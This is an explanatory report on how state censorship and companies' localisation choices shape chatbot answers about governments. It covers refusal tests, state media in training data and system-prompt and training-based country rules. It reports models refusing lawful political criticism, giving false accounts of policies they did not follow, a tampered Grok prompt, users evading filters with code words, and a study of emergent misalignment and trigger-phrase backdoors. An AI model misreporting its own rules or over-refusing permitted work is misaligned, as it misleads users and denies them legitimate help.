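When X hides one of Grok's posts in Turkey, people elsewhere can still read it, but a restriction that a model learns in training applies everywhere. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this happens. In one, several leading models were much less willing to criticise rulers who punish their critics, even though the requests came from Australia. In the other, chatbots described governments that control the press more favourably in the country's own language than in English. Neither study shows that a government asked for these results.

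### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Oversight Board put the same seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing an authority. It also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether the authority had done a good job, whether the user should support it and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two requests were to justify violence against the authority and to write a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

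The requests concerned ten places. The Board classed five as restrictive because they actively punish criticism of those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five as permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it chose four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It made every request five times, in English, for a total of 14,000 requests. Of these, 13,524 produced an answer and the rest failed for technical reasons.

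The Board counted a flyer or poem as a refusal if it praised the target or stayed neutral. Software sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390 answers.

| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and poems | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for others. The margin of error is wide, from 2.75 to 27, probably because the Board compared only ten places. Models also refused flyers more often than poems, and Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese models.

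The averages hide very large differences between models. The table shows refusals of critical flyers and poems for eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
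| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was somewhat reluctant to criticise anybody, while Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem. But when requests involved violence, Grok refused 89% of those about restrictive places and 61% of those about permissive ones.

The Board uses shorthand for model names, and its "Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5, from September 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so these figures show how chatbots behaved in March 2026 and are a poor guide to what one will do today.

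The models declined to give opinions about permissive and restrictive governments equally often. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. The models' written reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the answers that gave no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, compared with 12% when they gave the same answer about a permissive one.

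Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never recommended supporting a restrictive government, nearly always citing human rights, but advised against protesting in all five restrictive countries. This advice seems to reflect the risk to protesters more than support for the government. By contrast, both DeepSeek models always answered that there was no good reason to protest against the Chinese authorities, and all 60 opinions DeepSeek-V3 gave about China were favourable.

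### Rules that the models did not follow

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. It refused four of the five against Erdoğan, and in one of these refusals it claimed to have a policy that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

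Gemini 3 Pro also claimed that it could not criticise heads of state when it refused to write flyers against Mohammed bin Salman, yet it wrote every flyer against Trump, Charles and Erdoğan. Eight of the ten models, all except Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, claimed at least once that they could not produce such material about political leaders, but produced it at other times.

Other refusals cited real laws. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's lèse-majesté law, and Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. Neither law stops a person from writing a flyer in Australia.

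Unreliable explanations like these can mislead people. A user who believes a chatbot never criticises any leader has no reason to ask about another leader and see that the answer differs.

### Taiwan as a test

Taiwan is a democracy where people criticise the president freely, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places for critical flyers and poems, above one of the restrictive countries. If models refused because local law punishes critics, they should refuse requests about Taiwan about as often as requests about Japan. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of these critical requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% for Taiwan and an average of 47.5% for the other four.

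This is probably because the Claude models had learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject in general, perhaps because so much writing about it concerns the dispute with China. Taiwan's own laws can't explain it. Nor is it likely that the models simply absorbed Chinese propaganda, because China's state media attack Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and a model trained to share their views should criticise him readily. If the cause is general caution about Taiwan, Beijing's claims would make it harder for a Taiwanese voter to get help criticising her own government, without anybody having intended that. The problem is avoidable, since two other companies' models, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote all five flyers against Lai.

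Parts of the Board's table on Taiwan contradict its text. The rows for the Gemini and DeepSeek models appear to be swapped, as do the rows for the two GPT models. For instance, the Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash refused no critical material, but the table lists refusals under its name. The Claude figures above are consistent with the text.

### How state media reach a model

The Board used only English. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared languages and looked for a cause in the training data.

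The main case is China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes articles that newspapers print. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or sue AI companies that use their work. Developers who collect text from the open web therefore get a lot of state media.

The researchers compared about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected with nearly 190 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, a public collection of training data. They counted a page as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages mentioning Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer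 who excluded official websites would still collect most of this material.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what five commercial models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included state media.

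Waight and colleagues next experimented on Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained copies of it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. They then asked each copy political questions about China, and another model judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. Choosing the copy's answer 50% of the time would mean no difference.

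After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The original model described China as autocratic, but after retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democracy.

The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with the mainland's simplified Chinese. Of these, traditional Chinese, the standard script in Taiwan and Hong Kong, was affected most, followed by Japanese. Articles written for mainland newspapers could therefore affect an answer to someone in Taipei. English answers also changed, but less.

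This experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but it can't show how strong the effect is in a commercial chatbot. The model saw the state's articles late in its training, and later material tends to have more influence. The researchers acknowledge this and note that nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment's procedure resembles commercial training.

### The same question in two languages

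If commercial models have learned from state media, they should give more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants rated the answer originally given in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

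The researchers then used AI judges to compare more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern. All these percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much.

Finally, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, so the country's own media supply much of the text in that language. Where the press had little freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, answers in the local language differed little from those in English or were slightly more critical. Comparing the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave similar results.

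This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from free ones in many other ways. Chinese-speaking writers might also be more positive about China, with or without state control. The training experiment weakens this second objection, because scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese text.

The models in the original study are old, but the researchers have repeated the China test on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, a page of the project's website, reports that every model was still more favourable in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap on questions about China, at 59%, because its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares the models with each other in the same language, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English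 and Chinese. A model can therefore show almost no language gap because it repeats official positions to everyone.

A language gap also affects people outside the country that controls the press. Many people in Singapore, Malaysia and Australia use chatbots in Chinese, and they cannot tell that part of an answer came from a government script.

### How laws and companies rank

The law of the country where a company is based might also affect its chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked six legal systems by how well they protect expression through generative AI. The United States came first, followed by the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China. The ranking covers subjects such as copyright and sexual content as well as politics. It dates from October 2025, before the FTC proposed its policy on chatbots' accuracy.

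The researchers separately scored one model from each of eight companies, using 27 questions about matters such as usage rules, openness and support for different languages. They also sent each model 64 lawful but controversial requests in English, for example to argue for or against Taiwan's independence.

| Model | Overall score | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65.2% | 100% |
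| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58.4% | 91% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 57.9% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral) | 45.8% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 31.5% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 53% |

The overall score mostly measures things other than how freely a model answers. The test requests accounted for at most 16 of the 66 available points, so Mistral's model could answer 95% of the requests and still come sixth.

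On individual requests, the two Chinese models were the only ones that refused to set out the arguments for a position, and they did so only on subjects sensitive in China. The other models gave every argument, but some were more cautious when asked to turn a position into a Facebook post. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 58% of the posts and GPT-5 wrote 68%.

Home-country law explains the Chinese results well but little of the variation among the American companies, whose models answered between 73% and 100% of the requests under the same constitution. The models' behaviour can also change quickly. In a similar test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues in February 2024, Anthropic's model answered 36% of the requests and Google's 46%. The comparison is rough because the earlier test had fewer requests, but American law on free speech hardly changed between the two.

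In another test for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the Princeton researchers Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked models to argue each side. No model refused outright, but when asked for a social media post answering "no", the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time.

### Why would a model refuse?

Training data are the best explanation for the language gap, since the experiment on Llama 2 produced much the same effect. They explain the English refusals less well. A model that had learned from a government's praise of itself should repeat that praise, but in English most of the Board's models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments. Training data could still contribute to the refusals, because a model trained on many reports of Thais imprisoned for insulting the king may learn that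 the subject is dangerous. Researchers could check this with an open-weight model whose developer has also published the version from before post-training. If that version is already less likely to write critical text about restrictive countries, the cause is in the training data.

Caution about users' safety fits several details of the Board's results, including the frequent mentions of risk and the higher refusal rate for flyers. The flyer request may also have encouraged this caution, because it began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A flyer against Xi was therefore for a protest in China. The models received only the text and a bland system prompt, so they almost certainly couldn't tell that the request came from Australia. They could reasonably have inferred that the user was in China and in danger.

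This weakens one of the Board's conclusions. The Board warns that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against the Chinese government might get less help from a chatbot, but it did not test that case. An easy test would be to request the same flyer for a protest in Brisbane and for one in Chengdu. Refusals only for Chengdu would indicate that the models are responding to the risk to the protester, while refusals for both would indicate that they block criticism of Xi wherever the protest is held.

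Company policy probably explains much of the difference between models. GPT-5.2 refused about equally for both groups, as expected if OpenAI trained it to be wary of political advocacy in general. Many companies also forbid users to break local law, and training a model to enforce that rule could easily make its refusals match each country's laws. But a policy that Google applied to all its models would not explain why Gemini 3 Pro had a large gap and Gemini 3 Flash had none. The instructions that developers use to reward and discourage answers would largely show whether policy is the cause, but the companies keep them private.

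There is much less evidence that governments demanded these refusals. Turkey gave Grok's maker some of the clearest orders against a chatbot's political answers, but Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem about Turkish targets. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers against the king of Cambodia, although Cambodia has far less power over Google and Meta than China or the European Union does. Secret demands remain possible. The strongest sign of one would be a sudden change in answers about one government soon after it contacted the company, with no change in answers about neighbouring governments.

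Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, also doubts that most of this was deliberate. He writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that companies' failure to check their models could explain many of the effects. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on the two studies and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

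The most plausible explanation is that developers train models to avoid harm, and the models are most cautious about countries known for punishing critics. Restrictive laws would then affect answers abroad through their reputation, even if no official contacted a company. The Board calls the result "censorship-by-proxy", a term that fairly describes the effect on users but implies more intent than the evidence supports.

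### Objections to the evidence

The Board's main result is based on two requests, one for a flyer and one for a limerick. The five repeats don't show whether chatbots would treat a request for a speech or a newspaper column the same way. The Board also chose clearly repressive and clearly free countries, leaving out places in between, such as India, where the government objects to some criticism but people can still vote it out. Including them would show whether refusals rise steadily as a country becomes more repressive.

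The tests also bypassed the apps that most people use, which may know where the user is and could give stricter or more open answers. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues checked this by entering 12 of their requests by hand into each company's chatbot, and found about the same refusal rates. This suggests that the results also apply to the apps for ordinary controversies, but the sample was small, and some Chinese apps are stricter than the models they run on.

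The Board's independence is a smaller concern. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no part in the research, and Meta's own model had one of the larger gaps.

The most serious objection is that a refusal may protect someone. Thai courts can impose up to 15 years in prison for insulting the king, and a student in Bangkok who hands out a flyer that a chatbot wrote in seconds may not have considered the penalty. A developer could reasonably decide that its product should not make that mistake easier.

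But refusing is a crude way to protect people. A company whose model refuses treats the student in Bangkok and a Thai exile in Sydney alike, and assumes that it understands the danger better than protesters do. The models were also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although insulting him can lead to prison too. To protect the student, a model could ask where she planned to use the flyer, warn her about the law and then let her decide.

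## How can a company make one model answer differently by country?

To treat the student in Bangkok and the exile in Sydney differently, a company has to find out where each is and then change part of its system for only one of them. The table lists the six main ways to do this, from the shallowest, which leaves the model unchanged, to the deepest, which replaces it.

| Option | Cost | How closely it can follow a law | Can the user tell? |
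|---|---|---|---|
| Not offering the service | Lost customers, little engineering | Not closely: lawful answers disappear too | Yes |
| Blocking a topic in one country | Low | Poorly, since most questions on a topic are lawful | Usually, from a set message, but often not why |
| Filtering finished answers | Moderate: a second program checks every answer | Better on wording, badly on truth or intent | Yes if it blocks, no if it quietly asks for another answer |
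| A system prompt for one country | Very low to write, more to test | Fairly well, when the model obeys | Rarely |
| A separately trained version | High, and it recurs with each new model | Potentially well, with side effects that are hard to predict | Only if the company discloses it |
| A model built for one state | Highest | As closely as the state likes, including limits that no law requires | Users may know whose model it is, but not what it leaves out |

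### Withholding the service or a topic

A company can refuse accounts from a country by checking internet addresses, phone numbers or payment cards, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in Russia. People there lose help with homework and programming as well as political answers. Some will get in anyway through a VPN, a service that makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

Blocking a topic is less drastic. The app recognises a question on the restricted subject and shows a set message before the model writes anything. Google did this with elections in 2024. It announced the limits on Gemini in a post about India's general election, but Tech Monitor found that Gemini also declined to explain how to register to vote in the UK, and suggested Google Search instead. Google confirmed to TechCrunch that it was introducing the limits globally, so the UK refusal was deliberate. Google's *Supporting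 the UK General Election in 2024* describes the same policy as "an abundance of caution". One broad rule is much easier to run than a separate rule for each country's election law, but this one also blocked harmless answers about voter registration.

It can also be unclear which questions a topic covers. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reports that Gemini cited its policy on elections and political figures when asked about the shooting, which was a news event. 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* reports that Gemini would say where Israel was but not where Palestine was. 404 Media could not establish the cause, but a list of sensitive words could produce that result without anyone intending it.

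In March 2025, Gemini still avoided politics, among other subjects, according to Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025). Google has since loosened this restriction. According to Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), the Gemini app will show polling places, registration deadlines and live results. This official information doesn't include discussion of candidates, but Gemini was already comparing candidates in Brazil by March 2026.

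### An invented example of wrong locations

To apply a rule in only one country, a company has to know where each user is. Suppose country J bans a topic and a company blocks it there. The chatbot gets 1,000,000 questions on the topic worldwide, 2% of them from J. The company correctly locates 97% of the users in J and wrongly places 1% of everyone else there.

- J's users ask 20,000 questions. The company restricts 19,400 of them and misses 600.
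- People elsewhere ask 980,000 questions. The company wrongly restricts 9,800 of them.
- Of the 29,200 restrictions, 9,800 affect people outside J, which is about a third.

Even with both error rates this low, many of the restrictions affect outsiders, because people outside J ask 49 times as many questions as people inside it. If J supplied 20% of the questions, only about 4% of the restrictions would affect outsiders. The laws of small countries therefore affect outsiders the most, relative to their intended effect.

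Even if the company identified every user in J, a third of the restrictions would still be mistakes. Cutting the share of people outside J who are wrongly placed there from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the wrong restrictions to 980, or about 5% of all restrictions. But a company worried about a fine in J has more reason to work on the 600 users in J it misses, because J's regulator will complain about those, while the 9,800 people elsewhere may never know why they got no answer.

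The example also assumes that the company recognises the topic perfectly. In practice, it would misidentify some topics as well as some users' locations.

### Filters, and rules that disappear

A filter on finished answers can be more exact than a topic block, because it can let through a factual answer about a president and stop an insult. It has to work in every language people in the country use, and it slows the service unless the company shows text before checking it. Some companies show the text first, which is why users of DeepSeek and Yandex's Alice have seen answers disappear.

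Filters do badly when an answer's legality depends on something outside the text. A German court will ask whether an accusation is true, which a filter usually can't check. A history teacher who asks for a typical Holocaust denier's claim and its rebuttal needs an answer that contains the same words as illegal propaganda. Users can also get forbidden content past a filter by asking the model to misspell names or use a code.

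A company also has to keep a country's rule working when it updates its model. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from ranking candidates in March 2026, and ITS Rio put the same 12 questions to seven chatbots that month and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%. Meta AI changed most, from blocking election questions and ranking nobody in March to ranking candidates in every answer in May. Meta had replaced its Llama model with a new one called Muse in April, and ITS Rio thinks this may explain the change. If so, the block was part of the old system and Meta didn't rebuild it for the new one.

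The other results are mixed. Claude rose from 17% to 55% and ChatGPT from 82% to 91%, while DeepSeek fell from 73% to 36% and Grok from 100% to 82%. Gemini stayed at 91%. ITS Rio asked each chatbot a dozen questions, so one answer moves a figure by eight or nine points. It also counted any ordering as ranking, including an answer in which Claude declined to name the best candidate and then listed the contenders by their standing in the polls. A newspaper would call that reporting, and a company could reasonably have thought it lawful.

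### What one line in a system prompt can do

A company can use a country-specific system prompt, which its software adds when a user seems to be in that country. For Thailand, the company might write that the user is there, that insulting the king is a crime, and that the model should give factual information without insults and tell the user about the limit. This costs almost nothing, and unlike a keyword filter, the prompt can state a law's exceptions in ordinary words.

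The model has to interpret the instruction every time, so it may apply the rule to other kings by mistake, or a persistent user may persuade it to ignore the rule. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that the company's system prompt can substantially affect political answers but isn't foolproof.

A single instruction can change a model's answers worldwide. Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt for Grok's account on X, without retraining the model. Grok then began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's pay. It did so for users everywhere because they all shared the same prompt.

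xAI called the edit "unauthorized", The Decoder (2025) reports, and had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. The company did not name the person responsible or publish the altered text. Grok told users that it had orders to accept the genocide story as real, which at least fits the replies. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than two months later, another change to Grok's instructions led to the posts praising Hitler.

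Those replies were so strange that users noticed within hours. A subtler instruction would be much harder to spot. The New York Times tested for this by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied under the mid-May prompt that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. It did answer under the July prompt, which included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The newspaper concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. The reporters changed the prompts themselves, so their test is better evidence of a prompt's effect than a comparison of old screenshots.

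A company that writes prompts for 30 countries has 30 texts that could contain mistakes. If a programmer accidentally removes the condition that limits the Thai text to Thailand, users worldwide get that text at once. But the company can undo the mistake just as fast.

### Why changes made in training spread

A company can instead give the model extra post-training for one country and serve that version only there. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets this way because retraining a whole model for each one would cost too much. But the company has to repeat the extra training and testing whenever it releases a new model, or leave that country on an old one.

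Training a model to answer differently about one country can change its answers about others, because the same parameters produce its answers about every country and in every language. Suppose trainers reward it for declining a thousand requests to mock the Thai king. Those examples fit a rule against mocking this king, but they fit a rule about monarchs, heads of state or political satire equally well, and the model may learn any of these. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the general problem that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

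In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. None of the examples concerned politics or ethics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as praising Nazis or saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

In the same study, the broad effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. And when the researchers trained a model to write bad code only if the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the malicious answers also appeared almost only with that phrase. If a company trains a model to refuse only when a marker shows that the user is in a certain country, and the training examples give that country's law as the reason, the effects might therefore spread less than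 if it simply rewarded refusals.

That is an extrapolation, because insecure code is very different from lèse-majesté. The closest evidence on politics is the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which the effect of Chinese state media spread to other languages. Researchers could test the idea directly and cheaply by training an open-weight model to follow Thai law on the king and then asking it, in several languages, to mock the kings of Sweden and Spain.

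If the company serves the altered version only in Thailand, most of these side effects stay there. Thai users might still find that the model refuses to criticise a foreign president, even though Thai law may not require it to. If the company puts the same training into its one global model to save money, the side effects reach users everywhere.

### Versions for single states

Albergotti reports that in February 2026 OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's partner is G42, an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The version is meant for the Emirati government's own use and should be fluent in the local Arabic dialect. It may also restrict some content, and one person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would present a political line consistent with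 the monarchy's.

That hope goes beyond obeying a law. If Emirati law forbids insulting the ruler, a chatbot can comply by saying nothing, without presenting the government's view as its own. However, the remark comes from one unnamed person and describes what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to build. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought OpenAI shares a few months earlier, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to be accommodating.

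Officials in the UAE would use a specially trained version of ChatGPT, while the public would keep the global one. OpenAI plans to restrict the public's version where Emirati law prohibits content, and to tell users when that happens.

OpenAI's other announced pilot is far less contentious. The company's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes it as a version for students in Estonia that uses the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

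A state can also build its own model from scratch, which gives it control over both the training data and the answers. The UAE has tried for years to develop models that reflect its culture, but Albergotti thinks only the United States and China can build the most advanced models. A weaker national model has trouble keeping users if better ones are available. Albergotti also expects people in strict countries to turn to open models that run on their own computers or phones. That will suit dissidents who are comfortable with technology more than the average user, who will probably keep using the chatbot that came with the phone.

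### Why a rule in an app stays in the app

The first four options are all parts of a product. Another company that builds on the same model normally reaches it through a programming interface (API). It gets the model without the first company's app, topic blocks or system prompt, and writes its own. If a Bangkok firm sends its customers' questions through a server in Singapore, the model's developer sees a request from Singapore and may not know that the person asking is in Thailand.

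The firm that offers the product is therefore largely responsible for complying with local law, which is sensible if it knows that law. But the firm may not know what restrictions the model already contains. The Oversight Board wants developers to describe their safety measures to business and government customers in standardised documents, so that those customers can explain to users why an answer is missing.

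Open weights come with even fewer of the developer's controls because, as with the Chinese models, its filters are not included. Other people can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that China censors. Someone else could just as easily retrain an American open model to follow a government's restrictions.

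### What the companies call fixed

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on this subject. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, starts with commitments for every deployment. OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. A second set covers only the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, where localisation must not override the rules on objectivity and honesty. OpenAI says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts".

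The *Spec* makes an exception to the second set for "legal compliance". If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, OpenAI can omit it but promises to mark the omission in each response, stating what type of information was removed and why. It also promises to label legally required additions. Marking omissions would let readers know that something is missing and look for it elsewhere, but it would not help much if the law also forbade the notice.

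The *Spec* uses a question about Tiananmen Square as an example. The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and says that China censors them. Changing the subject or describing only the square's monuments counts as a violation. But the example belongs to a section, "No topic is off limits", that has the lowest of five levels of authority, and the promise about localisation protects only rules above that level. Other sections provide some protection, since they forbid the model to withhold important facts or to steer people by refusing to discuss a controversy. OpenAI could protect the section fully by moving it up one level.

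The larger gap is in who has to follow these rules. OpenAI encourages firms that use its API to follow the consumer commitments but doesn't require it. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the model complies, and the user may not know about the instruction. The Emirati government's version may also fall outside the consumer rules, since its users would be officials, not the general public. In that case, a chatbot that repeated the monarchy's line without saying so might not break any of OpenAI's written rules, unless it amounted to manipulation. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, but that promise also covers only its own products.

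OpenAI openly varies the extra information ChatGPT provides by country. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT shows live vote counts for the United States and Brazil, and official registration details for the United States only, while objectivity remains the default everywhere.

Anthropic also distinguishes between its own products and its customers'. On its own platforms, it wants Claude to give balanced information, avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. API users can set up Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic tested Claude's even-handedness mainly on American politics and did not assess it in other countries, so the results don't show how Claude treats parties in India or Turkey.

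Anthropic's constitution, a longer statement of how Claude should behave that it published in January 2026, also treats political balance as a default that business customers can adjust. Its absolute prohibitions cover things like biological weapons, not local speech law. But the constitution also says that, whatever a customer instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't tell them why. A bank or a ministry could narrow Claude's answers but should not be able to make it hide that something has been left out.

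Google puts more weight on local law. In its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court, Google says it offers Gemini, Search and YouTube worldwide while respecting each country's laws and the demands of local authorities. That statement doesn't cover what Google would do if those demands conflicted with human rights, which a company is unlikely to discuss in a plan written for a court.

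xAI promised openness about its instructions more than any fixed content, and the instructions themselves changed quickly. In May 2025 Grok's prompt warned it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. By July it was telling Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", Fortune (2025) reports. The openness was also incomplete. Among the prompts xAI had published, the programmer Simon Willison could not find an instruction that the company had blamed for that month's antisemitic posts.

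## How much of this pressure can the public see?

A company's published rules and prompts show how it wants its chatbot to behave, but not whether a government asked for any of that behaviour. Much of what outsiders know about official pressure comes from officials who publicised it themselves, as several American politicians did with their letters. In 2026 the Oversight Board requested more information under freedom-of-information laws and got almost nothing.

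### What 16 agencies replied

The Board wrote to agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It picked countries whose governments often ask social networks for removals or user data, and whose information laws work reasonably fast. It asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to do any of four things:

- obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about them
- obtain a model's replies to users
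- have a model produce, or not produce, specific text, images, audio or video
- have a model promote or avoid particular opinions, perspectives or factual claims

The Board also asked for the legal basis of any such contact, with data and examples. None of the agencies supplied the information, according to Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

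| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil, including the Supreme Federal Court and the federal police; Germany's Federal Network Agency; India's ministries for information technology, home affairs and broadcasting; the UK Home Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Answering would cost too much | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
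| No relevant policy; would neither confirm nor deny the rest | London's Metropolitan Police, citing national security and criminal investigations, among other grounds |
| Exempt as trade secrets, commercial confidence or intellectual property | India's Election Commission, which refused again on appeal |
| No formal response | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

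The Election Commission cited an exemption for trade secrets in its reply. That exemption normally protects documents an agency holds, so the commission may have corresponded with an AI company. But an official could also have cited the exemption without searching for any documents.

The British science department's reply is less informative. The department includes the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, so it probably has a lot of correspondence to search, most of it unrelated to political answers. The Board narrowed its request and received no further reply.

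### Why "no records" proves little

Twelve agencies said they had no such information or no relevant policy. An agency that had never contacted an AI company would say this, but so might one whose officials had phoned one, because information laws give access to records and a call or a meeting without minutes may leave none. An agency can also make requests without having a policy on them.

Another body may hold the records. The Board's Brazilian list did not include the Superior Electoral Court, whose rules for the 2026 election cover chatbots.

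Agencies can also read a question narrowly. India's IT ministry was one of the twelve, yet it had sent companies the two advisories of March 2024 and sent X the formal notice about Grok in January 2026. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the ministry not counting X as an AI company or the Board asking about a different period. Still, anyone who took the reply to mean that the ministry had never intervened would be wrong.

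The Board did not send information requests to China, Turkey, Russia or the United States, where some of the best-documented pressure has occurred. Such requests are least useful where a government is willing to censor chatbots and free to ignore questions about it.

### What the AI companies publish

AI companies publish more than the agencies did, but nearly all of it concerns demands for user data, such as police requests for a suspect's prompts or the name behind an account. These disclosures matter to users who fear that officials will read their questions, but they don't show whether a government asked a company to change its chatbot's answers.

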